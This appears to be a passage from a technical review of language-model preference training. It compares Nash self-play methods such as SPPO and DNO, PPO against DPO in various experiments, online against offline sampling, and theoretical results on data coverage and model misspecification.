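| INPO | Fixed reference model, plus a pull towards the last policy | Regularised | Final |
| Nash Prox | Adds a slow-moving second anchor | Regularised | Final |
| EGPO | Trial step before each real one | Regularised, and more slowly the original | Final |
| MPO, COMAL | Periodically replaces the reference model | Original | Final |
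| ONPO | Uses past win rates as a forecast | Original | Final, if there is only one Nash policy |

These guarantees depend on conditions that may not hold for text. COMAL's theorem assumes there is a Nash policy that gives some probability to every response the initial model can write. ONPO's condition fails if the Nash policy uses a response that has an equally good paraphrase, because dividing the probability between the two in any proportion also gives a Nash policy. Tiapkin and colleagues object that EGPO's practical version requires sampling uniformly from all possible responses, which is impractical when responses are sentences.

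Three rounds are also too few for the convergence rates to mean much. For plain self-play, the bound in the ONPO paper limits the average policy's error to 4√D/√T after T rounds, where D is the largest possible KL divergence from the starting policy. The error can't exceed 1, so with T = 3 the bound is informative only if D is below 0.19, and D is far larger than that for a language model.

### Exploration and games with other players

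Many of these theorems take the win rates as given, but a developer learns them only by sampling and comparing responses. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* constructs a game in which INPO fails because the current policy almost never writes the responses it needs to learn about. The number of samples required grows exponentially as the KL penalty gets weaker. At a penalty strength of 0.01, INPO has at least a 50% chance of making no real progress even after 9 billion sampled pairs. At 0.1, the same formula places almost no limit on how quickly INPO could succeed. The game is a worst case, so the result doesn't show that INPO fails this way on ordinary prompts.

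The paper's remedy, ENPO, also samples from an explorer policy, an opponent chosen because it is likely to expose parts of the game that the data covers poorly. To stabilise training, an extra loss term keeps the main policy likely to produce its own recent responses. In theory, ENPO removes the exponential requirement. In experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a simplified version outperformed the RLHF and Nash methods it was compared with.

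A multiplayer variant, MNPO, trains the policy against several opponents, which can include earlier versions of itself or different models. Stackelberg variants use a sequential game like the one described earlier.

### SPPO with a small judge

Wu and colleagues started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and used about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, split evenly across three rounds. The policy generated five responses per prompt. PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters, compared the responses, and training used only the best and worst.

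The Mistral model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 17.11% to 24.79%, then 26.89%, and finally 28.53%. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it rose from 22.92% to 38.77%. The Mistral model's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, barely changed, from 7.51 to 7.59 out of 10.

Wu and colleagues also trained the Mistral model with iterative DPO, using the same prompts and judge. Its score peaked at 24.23% in the second round and fell to 22.30% in the third. A public model from the company Snorkel, also trained with iterative DPO on the same prompts and judge, scored 26.39%. SPPO's lead is 4.3 points over the best of Wu and colleagues' own iterative DPO models but only 2.1 points, about half as much, over Snorkel's.

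Accurate win rates seem to have mattered little. When Wu and colleagues estimated them from only the best and worst responses instead of all five, the final score was 28.26%. This weakens the objection that SPPO needs a hundred comparisons per response, but it suggests that much of the benefit comes from knowing which response is better.

An overconfident judge is a more serious problem. In *S-SPPO*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that PairRM often gives extreme probabilities to pairs of responses with nearly the same meaning. SPPO then trains the model strongly on a difference that may not exist, and its performance can decline over training. S-SPPO moves each win rate closer to 0.5 the more similar the responses are. At a similarity of 0.9, for example, a win rate of 0.9 becomes 0.54. S-SPPO also keeps the model's internal representations of the two responses apart. With both changes,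 a Llama-3-8B model reached 47.46%.

INPO also scored well, reaching 42.6% when trained from a supervised fine-tuned Llama-3-8B. But the INPO and SPPO runs started from different models, so we can't tell from their scores which loss is better. None of these figures compares self-play with a well-tuned PPO baseline.

### Practical DNO and iterative DPO

The practical version of DNO drops the win rates. Because win rates lie between 0 and 1, the target p in DNO's loss can't exceed σ(1), about 0.73. Rosset and colleagues note that multiplying the win rates and the KL coefficient by the same number leaves the ideal update unchanged but pushes p closer to 1. They then keep only pairs with a clear winner and treat p as exactly 1, which turns the loss into DPO's, with the current policy as the reference model.

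Wu and colleagues describe practical DNO as essentially iterative DPO, and Tsai and colleagues agree that the two differ only in how they build the pairs. Practical DNO adds a stronger model's response to each set of candidates and reuses some pairs from earlier rounds. Its judge also scores each response on a single scale. Pairs built from one set of these scores can't form a cycle, so in practice the method discards the cyclic preferences that motivated the game formulation.

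Tsai and colleagues at the software company Synopsys reimplemented the method from its published description. They used the UltraFeedback prompts in three rounds, collecting five responses from the policy and one from GPT-4o for each prompt. GPT-4o rated all six from 0 to 6. The team treated any response rated at least 5 as a winner and paired it with each response rated at least two points lower. When a policy response outscored GPT-4o's, a one-point lead was enough, because GPT-4o tends to favour its own answers.

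The table shows length-controlled win rates on the AlpacaEval 2.0 prompts, with GPT-4o as both the opponent and the judge.

| Model | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Offline DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 31.7% | 39.0% | 41.6% | 45.3% | 37.0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 6.8% | 9.9% | 13.6% | 18.4% | 7.1% |

After three rounds, the small Llama model beat Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which scored 41.4%. Average response length grew from 2,237 to 3,786 characters for Llama and from 1,375 to 7,506 for Mistral. When larger open models from the same families replaced GPT-4o as the rater, the final scores were 40.1% for Llama and 16.3% for Mistral, so the method doesn't depend on GPT-4o's ratings. These scores aren't comparable with SPPO's because SPPO's evaluation used GPT-4 Turbo as the opponent and judge.

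Tsai and colleagues then removed parts of the procedure in a separate set of Llama runs.

| Version | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| No GPT-4o responses | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| GPT-4o's response always wins | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that GPT-4o's response won | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
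| No pairs from earlier rounds | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

Each change lowered the length-controlled win rate by roughly 6 to 9 points. The last version started from a different checkpoint, and its win rate was 9.9 points lower than that of a matched run. But most of the raw win rates barely changed, and the full procedure produced the longest responses. The apparent value of these components therefore depends heavily on a length correction that nobody has validated for responses this long.

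The number of responses the policy generated per prompt made little difference. When it generated only one, every training pair compared that response with GPT-4o's, so the policy never played against itself, but the run still scored 44.9%. This is fairly strong evidence that, in this setup, most of the gain came from repeated feedback and a strong teacher, and little from self-play.

All these results come from single training runs, so differences of a few points could be noise. GPT-4o wrote the teacher's responses, rated the candidates, supplied the opposing answers and judged the final test, so part of the gain may come from responses that merely sound more like GPT-4o.

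In the same study, SPPO scored 31.3% and online DPO 29.9%, both below the untrained Llama model's 31.7%. Tsai and colleagues tried only two learning rates for these two methods and drew no conclusions about either. Switching between those rates changed win rates by 5 to 10 points across their experiments, so these runs are not good evidence that DNO beats SPPO.

### SPIN plays against demonstrations

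SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) also trains a model against its earlier versions, but it uses no preference judgements. It takes prompts and example responses from a supervised fine-tuning dataset, as *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) explains. The example response always counts as the winner and a response from the model's previous version as the loser. A DPO-style loss then widens the gap between them.

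SPIN therefore aims to imitate the examples. Once the model's responses have the same distribution as the examples, there is no difference left to learn from. SPIN's goal depends only on who wrote the response, unlike a Nash policy, which depends on what people prefer. Li and colleagues point out that the labels are misleading when an example is no better than the model's own response, or even worse. The run in which GPT-4o's response always counted as the winner used a similar rule, but with examples from GPT-4o instead of a fine-tuning dataset. By the third round of the main Llama run, the policy's response beat GPT-4o's in 7,602 pairs, all of which SPIN's rule would have labelled the wrong way round. GPT-4o's response won in 6,057 pairs, though the one-point margin inflated the policy's count.

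## Experiments comparing PPO with direct preference optimisation

By early 2024, models trained with DPO led many academic benchmarks, while the developers of ChatGPT and Claude relied on reward models and PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, suspected that academic groups got poor results from PPO because they ran it badly. They tuned PPO and compared it with DPO and iterative DPO on two dialogue datasets and two sets of programming problems.

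### Dialogue

On HH-RLHF, every model started from Llama 2 7B. DPO used the dataset's human comparisons, while iterative DPO used the model's own responses, labelled by a reward model. GPT-4 compared responses to 100 test queries. It judged each pair in both orders, and the pair counted as a tie if the two verdicts differed. Human raters also compared responses, with four raters per pair.

| Comparison | Judge | PPO preferred | Tie | Rival preferred |
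|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO against DPO | GPT-4 | 42% | 28% | 30% |
| PPO against DPO | People | 45% | 26% | 29% |
| PPO against iterative DPO | GPT-4 | 36% | 36% | 28% |
| PPO against iterative DPO | People | 38% | 29% | 33% |

With only 100 queries, these leads are fairly uncertain. Two equally good models would produce a split at least as uneven as 42 to 30 about one time in five, and one at least as uneven as 36 to 28 nearly two times in five. GPT-4 also agreed with people on only about 60% of the pairs. Still, both judges put PPO ahead, and a public OpenAssistant reward model not used in training also scored PPO highest. Its average scores were 0.532 for the supervised model, 0.611 for DPO, 0.678 for iterative DPO and 0.718 for PPO. On these scores, iterative DPO closed about 63% of the gap between DPO and PPO.

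### Safety

SafeRLHF has separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Xu and colleagues merged them into one preference: the more helpful response wins if both are safe, and otherwise the safer one wins. They graded the results with two models from the dataset's developers and measured helpfulness relative to Beaver, a model the same developers had released.

In the main comparison, PPO gave safe responses 99.5% of the time with a helpfulness score of 1.69. After four rounds, iterative DPO matched PPO on safety, at 99.9%, but its helpfulness score was only −2.96. Ordinary DPO gave safe responses 95.8% of the time, with a helpfulness score of −2.86.

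The figures for ordinary DPO come from a run on filtered data, and those for PPO from a run on all the pairs. The paper's appendix gives results for both methods under each filter, and which method ranks higher depends on the filter.

| Training pairs | PPO: safe responses | PPO: helpfulness | DPO: safe responses | DPO: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.5% | 1.69 | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Without pairs of two unsafe responses | 92.6% | 5.88 | 80.8% | 2.46 |
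| Only pairs of one safe and one unsafe response | 94.9% | −8.04 | 95.8% | −2.86 |

PPO is well ahead in the first two rows, but DPO is ahead on both measures in the last. The preference pairs used there don't show which of two safe answers is more helpful, so the reward model learned only about safety, and the PPO policy often refused to answer. A gap in the preference data can therefore harm PPO more than DPO.

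DPO also depended more than PPO on the starting model. When DPO started from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, only 55.4% of its responses were safe. Fine-tuning that model on SafeRLHF's safe responses before applying DPO raised the figure to 71.8%. With PPO, the same step barely changed safety, from 99.5% to 99.6%, but raised helpfulness from 1.69 to 4.47.

### Programming problems

APPS and CodeContests contain competitive programming problems with test cases. In PPO training, a program earned a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. The experiments used no reward model, so they test how well each method learns from nearly perfect feedback. They provide no evidence on whether fitting a reward model to human comparisons is a good idea.

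On CodeContests, each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, ran them on the public tests and submitted 10. With Code Llama 34B as the base, the PPO model solved 22.4% of the test problems, compared with 15.2% for the supervised model, 3.2% for iterative DPO and 0% for DPO. The previous best was 16.4%, by DeepMind's 41-billion-parameter AlphaCode. The DPO model learned from correct and incorrect programs in the dataset, and after one pass it wrote mostly meaningless fragments.

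On APPS, PPO's benefit depended on model size. The table gives the share of introductory problems each model solved within five attempts.

| Code Llama size | Supervised | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 13 billion | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 34 billion | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

PPO did not improve the 7B model, but it raised the 34B model's success rate on harder problems, from 10.1% to 18.0% at interview level and from 3.9% to 9.1% at competition level.

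For iterative DPO, Xu and colleagues sampled five programs per APPS problem from the base model and, if none passed, used a correct solution from the dataset as the winner. This made the task harder, because on difficult problems the winner was often code the model hadn't written. They trained DPO for one pass because it was already making the model worse, whereas they ran PPO for 16 passes and kept the checkpoint with the best validation score. The code results are strong evidence that PPO can learn from test results, but weak evidence that DPO can't do so with truly fresh samples.

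### How tuning changed PPO

The same paper shows how much a PPO baseline can vary. Xu and colleagues started from a version with batches of 64 responses and added three techniques in turn. Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages in each batch, so the size of an update doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. Larger batches make the average over samples less noisy. The third technique slowly moves the reference model towards the policy by averaging its weights with the policy's, so the KL penalty no longer ties the policy to its exact starting point.

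| Version | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition level | HH-RLHF reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 38.6% | 3.9% | 0.532 |
| PPO with small batches | 18.0% | 1.1% | 0.706 |
| + advantage normalisation | 38.1% | 4.6% | 0.716 |
| + large batches | 42.3% | 7.5% | 0.716 |
| + moving reference model | 44.4% | 9.1% | 0.718 |

PPO's very poor result in the second row was due to its configuration, so that row alone is misleading evidence against using PPO on code models. Normalising the advantages only brought the model back to about the supervised model's level on introductory problems, and the other two changes produced the gain over the supervised model.

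On dialogue, however, these techniques made little difference. Even small-batch PPO scored 0.706, above iterative DPO's 0.678, so their absence probably doesn't explain why PPO had looked weak on chat benchmarks. The KL penalty mattered more. Raising its coefficient β from 0.1 to 0.2 cut PPO's reward from 0.718 to 0.629, while DPO's fell only from 0.611 to 0.597. PPO scored higher at both settings, but its lead shrank from 0.107 to 0.032.

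### The same labels for both methods

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, asked how much the algorithm matters compared with a developer's other choices. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an open chat model, and tested on 11 benchmarks in six categories. For each dataset, they trained the DPO model and PPO's reward model on the same comparisons, and drew PPO's prompts from that dataset.

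PPO had a higher average score than DPO on all five datasets, by between 0.1 and 1.2 points out of 100. The mean difference of 0.7 was statistically significant. The choice of data mattered far more. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average ranged from 51.5 with one set of Chatbot Arena votes to 61.0 with UltraFeedback. The starting model averaged 56.8.

PPO led overall. On average it was 2.9 points better than DPO at coding, 2.3 at safety and 1.3 at reasoning, but 2.5 points worse at truthfulness. Nearly all the safety gain came from the other set of Chatbot Arena votes, where DPO scored 67.3 and PPO 79.4. On the remaining four datasets, their safety scores differed by at most 0.7 points. The coding gain is more convincing because it appeared on every dataset. Ivison and colleagues also noticed that PPO-trained models were much more likely to write out their reasoning when given a maths problem,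 which may explain the better reasoning scores.

Better reward models did little to improve the policies trained with PPO. Picking the best of 16 responses from the starting model raised scores by 5.8 points with a 13-billion-parameter reward model and by 10.3 with a 70-billion-parameter one. When PPO trained against the same two reward models, the larger one raised the policy's average only from 62.2 to 62.8, mainly because the score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, went from 53% to 58%. Another 13B reward model, trained on more varied data, did much better than the first 13B model on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models (79.8 against 61.0), but produced a slightly worse policy.

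The larger reward model did help PPO use prompts that had no labelled responses, which offline DPO cannot do. With prompts from GSM8K's training set, the best policy solved 62% of the test problems, up from 46% before preference training. But when the team added maths and coding prompts to UltraFeedback to improve the model generally, its average score fell.

The results were similar with a newer base model, Llama 3 8B. DPO averaged 64.1, while PPO averaged 64.9 with an 8B reward model and 65.8 with a 70B one. DPO was offline in all these runs, so PPO's small lead may come partly from training on its own responses.

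### Online against offline training

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, isolated the effect of fresh samples by using IPO's loss for both online and offline training. A preference model with 11 billion parameters replaced human raters, labelling the data and judging the final policies. The offline version trained directly on the labelled pairs. The online version used the same labelled pairs to train a smaller preference model, which then labelled pairs of responses from the current policy.

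The online policies generally won more often at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and had a higher peak win rate on all four datasets. The difference was large for summarisation and helpfulness but smaller for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena. Tang and colleagues gave the offline runs an advantage in tuning by pooling results from many settings for them, while using one fixed setting for the online runs. However, they did not try to equalise computation, and doing so would have favoured the offline runs.

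They then tested five possible explanations for the gap.

Online training might do better simply because it sees a wider range of responses. One experiment tested this by saving every pair from an online run, shuffling them and using them as an offline dataset. This barely improved offline training, except on Chatbot Arena. Training on the pairs in their original order would have repeated the online run exactly, so the order matters. Light shuffling did no harm, which suggests that the samples can be slightly out of date.

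Another experiment tested whether poor responses in the offline data explained the offline policy's weaker performance. When both responses in every pair came from the strong final online policy, the offline policy still improved only slightly on its starting point. The weak starting policy would rarely have written such responses itself.

A third possible explanation for the offline policies' worse responses was that these policies are worse at telling good responses from bad. Separate preference models were more accurate than policies of the same size, but a policy's accuracy didn't predict the quality of its responses. Offline policies ranked 60–70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, while online policies, which produced better responses, stayed at around 50% or below.

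The contrastive loss wasn't solely responsible for the gap either. When the team replaced IPO with plain imitation of the better response in each pair, the gap remained on most datasets, although shuffled online data now worked about as well as online training. Model size was the last explanation tested. The gap narrowed slowly as policies grew to 11 billion parameters, but it didn't close.

Drawing at least one response in each pair from the starting model helped offline training. This keeps the data close to what the policy generates early in training, much as in the first steps of an online run.

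None of these experiments used PPO. The online version is the same kind of algorithm as the online IPO described earlier, so its success is evidence for using fresh samples in general, and it supports online DPO and self-play as much as PPO. The policies were also small and old by current standards, and a preference model provided both the labels and the final evaluations.

### How fresh the samples need to be

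Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often DPO refreshed its data. One copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated responses while another trained, and the generator received the trained weights every s updates. Training was fully online when s = 1 and offline when the generator never changed. Every version used the same public reward model to choose preference pairs for chat prompts and the same answer checker to choose them for maths problems.

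The reinforcement learning baseline was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that replaces the critic with the average score of several responses to the same prompt. The table shows accuracy on Math500, length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, and scores on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark.

| Method | Math500 | AlpacaEval (GPT-4 Turbo as judge) | AlpacaEval (GPT-4o as judge) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4o as judge) |
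|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 27.3% | 32.0% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 39.4% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% | 61.1% | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% | 62.8% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 59.1% | 54.3 |

Training online instead of offline raised DPO's win rate by 23 points with GPT-4o as the judge, while online DPO and GRPO were less than 4 points apart. Online DPO did better on AlpacaEval, GRPO did better on Arena-Hard with this judge, and their difference on maths was within the margin of error. The offline pairs came from the starting model and the same judge labelled them, so unfamiliar data or worse labels can't explain why offline DPO fell behind. The most likely cause is that the samples became outdated as the policy changed.

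Semi-online training kept most of the benefit. On maths, even s = 100 gave 58.9%, and a developer can generate all the responses for each block of 100 updates in parallel. On chat prompts, s = 100 was unstable. Lanchantin and colleagues also found that DPO training often diverged suddenly until they changed an optimiser setting, so online DPO also has tuning problems.

This experiment provides limited evidence about PPO because it used GRPO, which has no critic, and made only one update per batch, so PPO's clipping never took effect. The chat reward model also favoured long responses, and the team countered this only by choosing checkpoints on a length-adjusted score.

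### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Most recent comparisons use GRPO or another relative of PPO as the reinforcement learning method. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K in about 240 runs with the same code. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO called SGRPO solved 58.0% of the test problems, supervised fine-tuning 54.4% and offline DPO 49.1%. DPO's pairs came from the model's own attempts, so this again mostly compares samples generated during training with samples generated beforehand.

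The lead depended on model size and on the version of GRPO. At 0.5 billion parameters, DPO was slightly ahead, with 34.0% against 32.5%. Two other versions of GRPO solved only 39.6% and 5.2% at the larger size, so a comparison using either would have favoured DPO. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the 1.5B models trained by five different methods scored within 0.54 points of one another. Li concludes that the choice of algorithm mattered mainly for producing answers in the expected format. The ranking of the offline methods reversed at 7 billion parameters, but the study ran no online method at that size.

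Li also tried 20 versions of DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, with five runs each. None was significantly better than the original, and one, SimPO, was significantly worse. Changing DPO's loss is therefore unlikely to make up for stale data.

Two other papers also use HH-RLHF. In *Ultra-DPO* (2026), DPO had a higher win rate than GRPO while both policies were still close to the reference model. As training moved the policies further away, DPO's win rate peaked and then fell, even though it kept getting better at ranking held-out pairs. GRPO's win rate kept rising over the range tested. Which method wins can therefore depend on when training stops. The result also fits Tang and colleagues' finding that ranking accuracy is a weak indicator of the quality of what a policy writes.

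*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compares DPO with a method it calls "direct reward", using each model's win rate against the original instruction-tuned model, excluding ties.

| Model and starting point | DPO | Direct reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | 46.9% | 72.4% |
| Qwen, after further supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 73.8% |
| Gemma, instruction-tuned | 47.1% | 68.4% |
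| Gemma, after further supervised fine-tuning | 54.2% | 75.9% |

Direct reward did better in three of the four cases. For Qwen, though, changing the starting point shifted DPO's result by 35 points and reversed the ranking. Supervised fine-tuning alone had already brought Qwen to 79.0%. Xu and colleagues found DPO similarly sensitive to its starting point on SafeRLHF.

### PPO's lead once DPO has fresh samples

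On chat tasks, PPO seems to lose most of its advantage when DPO also gets fresh samples and the same judge. In the HH-RLHF tests, people preferred PPO to offline DPO by 16 percentage points but to iterative DPO by only 5, a margin that could easily be noise. Lanchantin and colleagues found no consistent lead for GRPO over online DPO. In the 2024 study by Guo and colleagues, human raters preferred online DPO to RLHF. The main exception is SafeRLHF, where iterative DPO became as safe as PPO but stayed much less helpful. Xu and colleagues don't explain why, and no other study here repeats the test.

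Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, come closest to a direct test of the optimiser. They ran DPO, PPO and GRPO on samples from the policy, with the same reward model and about 7,500 prompts. GRPO, not PPO, gave the best results overall, so policy gradients may keep some advantage over DPO when the data and reward model are the same. Having the model write out its reasoning before answering helped with all three algorithms. With GRPO and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it raised the average chat score from 35.8 to 44.0.

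The case for PPO remains strongest on hard programming problems, but nobody has settled whether DPO would match it there. Online DPO needs both a correct and an incorrect answer to each problem. This did little harm on Math500, where the starting model was right 47% of the time. But the supervised 34B code model solved only 3.9% of competition-level APPS problems in five attempts, so nearly all of its samples on such problems would fail and give online DPO no pairs, though PPO could still use them.

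## When learning a reward first helps: the theory

In theory, PPO should do no better than offline DPO, because both learn from the same comparisons and, with perfect optimisation and rich enough models, reach the same policy. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. If the reward models can express exactly the same reward functions as the policies, and the policies include DPO's best solution, then fitting a reward model and optimising it leads to the same policy as DPO.

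They add that a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it was fitted to, and that sampling from the policy adds no human judgements. So the gaps measured in experiments must arise because real training doesn't meet all of the proof's assumptions.

### Solutions that only DPO can reach

According to Theorem 4.1 of Xu and colleagues, every policy that PPO can produce from a dataset also minimises DPO's loss, but PPO cannot produce every policy that minimises DPO's loss. They argue that some of the additional policies DPO can reach are bad.

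The first half of the proof starts with any reward model that fits the comparisons as well as possible. The best policy for that model has an implicit reward with the same score differences, so it also minimises DPO's loss. The second half is a counterexample with three responses and one comparison, in which y₁ beat y₂.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises DPO's loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
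| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

DPO's loss here is log(1 + (b/a)^β), where a and b are the policy's probabilities for y₁ and y₂. It reaches its minimum whenever b is zero, no matter how much probability the policy gives y₃. PPO can't produce the middle policy because the KL penalty is infinite for a response that the reference model never gives.

A real language model gives every response some probability, because the softmax function that produces its token probabilities never outputs exactly zero. Suppose the reference probabilities of y₁, y₂ and y₃ are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, and 73% of labels rank y₁ above y₂, so that the best score gap between them is finite. With β = 0.1, a policy that outputs y₃ 90% of the time can still minimise DPO's loss. But a reward model can make the same mistake here. No comparison involves y₃, so scoring it 0.61 above y₁ doesn't increase the training loss, and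 optimising those scores exactly leads to the same bad policy.

More generally, when the reference model and the policy both give every response nonzero probability, each policy corresponds to one reward function, up to a constant. If the reward models are also unrestricted, the two sets of solutions are equal and the strict part of the theorem fails.

Xu and colleagues examined which solution training tends to find, using small networks on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses. For one response that the data didn't cover, DPO raised the probability from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some uncovered responses, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them.

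### Why offline methods need broader data

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) object that the counterexample allows unlimited errors in DPO's implicit reward and treats preferences as certain. They instead assume that the implicit reward is accurate on average for responses drawn from the reference model, and show that DPO can still fail.

Suppose y₁ and y₂ are equally good, the reference model gives each half the time, and β = 0.1. If the implicit reward is too low by 0.1 for both, each one's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.184. The remaining 63% of the probability can all go to y₃, which the reference model never gives. The KL divergence is then infinite, even though the mean squared error is only 0.01.

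This proof also uses a response with zero reference probability, but a milder form of the problem remains without one. If the reference model produces y₃ one time in a million, the same policy has a KL penalty of about 0.8, which is still large when the good responses don't differ at all.

A reward model would have to score y₃ about 1.4 above the others to cause the same failure. This is possible if its scores lie between −1 and 1, but a response with a reference probability of e^−100 would need a gap of about 10, which is more than that range allows. Developers commonly clip or normalise reward scores, but DPO's implicit reward has no comparable limit. Bounded scores and a KL penalty on the policy's own samples therefore protect RLHF against responses that the reference model would almost never write.

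Song and colleagues express this through coverage, meaning how far a policy can raise any response's probability above its probability under the reference model. If the average squared error of the reward is ε, the shortfall from the best policy is at most of the order of

C_all · √ε for DPO, and C_near · √ε for RLHF

C_all is the largest such increase for any policy. C_near is the largest among policies whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most 2R/β, where R is the largest absolute score the reward model can output. Exact RLHF always stays within that limit, so its bound is never worse than DPO's.

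For text, C_all is so large that DPO's guarantee is empty, but C_near can be enormous too. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the KL limit is 40, so a policy can still always give one response whose probability under the reference policy is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. The theorem ranks the two guarantees, but RLHF's is useful only if C_near is reasonably small.

For online methods, the theorem requires coverage of every policy within the KL limit. Raheja and Pochhi summarise it as requiring coverage only of the optimal policy, but Song and colleagues conjecture that this isn't enough for RLHF.

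They also tested their explanation by adding a KL penalty to offline DPO. The penalty is computed on fresh samples, which need no labels or reward model. On TL;DR, this method, HyPO, raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut its KL divergence from 69 to 49. The win rate was still below published PPO results for the same setup, so poor control of the KL divergence seems to explain only part of DPO's deficit.

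### When a model can't express the right answer

Coverage concerns the data. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) instead assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and study what happens when a model is misspecified, meaning no setting of its weights gives the right answer. They measure success by the true reward minus the KL penalty.

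| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the best policy | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy can't | RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

One example covers both of the lopsided cases. Responses a₁ and a₂ each have a true reward of 1, a₃ has a reward of 0, and the reference model gives all three equally often. The policy is restricted so that the log-probability of a₃ is always halfway between those of a₁ and a₂, so it can make a₃ less likely only by favouring one of a₁ and a₂ over the other.

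RLHF learns the true rewards and then picks the best policy available. At β = 0.1, that policy puts nearly all its probability on one good response and achieves an objective of about 0.89. DPO's policy is fitted to all the comparisons at once. People are indifferent between a₁ and a₂, which pushes the probabilities of those two responses together, and the comparisons of each with a₃ push the policy equally in opposite directions, so they cancel. DPO therefore stays at the reference model, which gives the bad response, a₃, a third of the time and achieves an objective of 0.67.

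Now suppose the policy is unrestricted but the reward model must score a₃ halfway between a₁ and a₂. The best fit gives all three the same score, so RLHF learns nothing, while DPO finds the best policy.

When both models are limited in exactly the same way, RLHF and offline DPO again tie, though online DPO can beat both. But fresh samples don't help in the example with the restricted policy, where online DPO also stays at the reference model, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring its objective close to RLHF's. In the experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, fresh samples removed most of DPO's deficit, which suggests that a restricted policy wasn't the main cause there.

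Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, call this example degenerate because it is symmetric and DPO only leaves the policy unchanged. In their own example, DPO makes the policy worse. Three equally likely responses have rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the policy has one parameter, θ, and gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1.

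Raising the first response's probability therefore lowers the probability of the second, which is the best response. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO raises θ to fit them. At β = 1, the average reward then falls from 1 to about 0.85, whereas exact RLHF with the true rewards would raise it to about 1.4. If most comparisons were between the first two responses, DPO would change θ in the right direction. DPO can therefore fail when the policy is restricted, even if the reference model covers every response, as it does here.

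Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, gives each training response an extra variable that absorbs the part of the reward the policy can't express. A Llama 3.1 8B model trained with AuxDPO on UltraFeedback answered 39.3% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject knowledge test, compared with 27.1% when trained with DPO and 25.4% before training. They didn't compare AuxDPO with PPO, so the result supports their diagnosis of DPO's problem but doesn't show that RLHF avoids it in practice.

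Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-2-large. They weakened the policy by freezing half its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. As the theory predicts, RLHF did better with the weak policy and online DPO did better with the weak reward model. They also cite the original DPO paper as a case where DPO beat PPO because the reward model was weak. A weak reward model can't fully explain that result, because in the film-review test DPO also beat PPO trained on the true scores.

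### Why a reward may take less data to learn

A reward model may need fewer comparisons than a policy to learn the right answer, even when both can express it. A reward model scores a finished response, while a policy has to choose each token before the rest exists, so the right probability for a token depends on every way the response could continue. Shi and colleagues show that this dependence can hide a simple pattern in the reward.

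In one example, a response has two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on only k of its d features. The best policy's preference for the first token also depends on what the reference model is likely to write next, so it can depend on all d features. With n comparisons, a reward model's squared error can shrink in proportion to k log d / n, while DPO's can't shrink faster than d / n. With 1,000 features, of which 10 matter, the reward model would need roughly one-fourteenth as many comparisons as DPO to reach the same error, ignoring constants.

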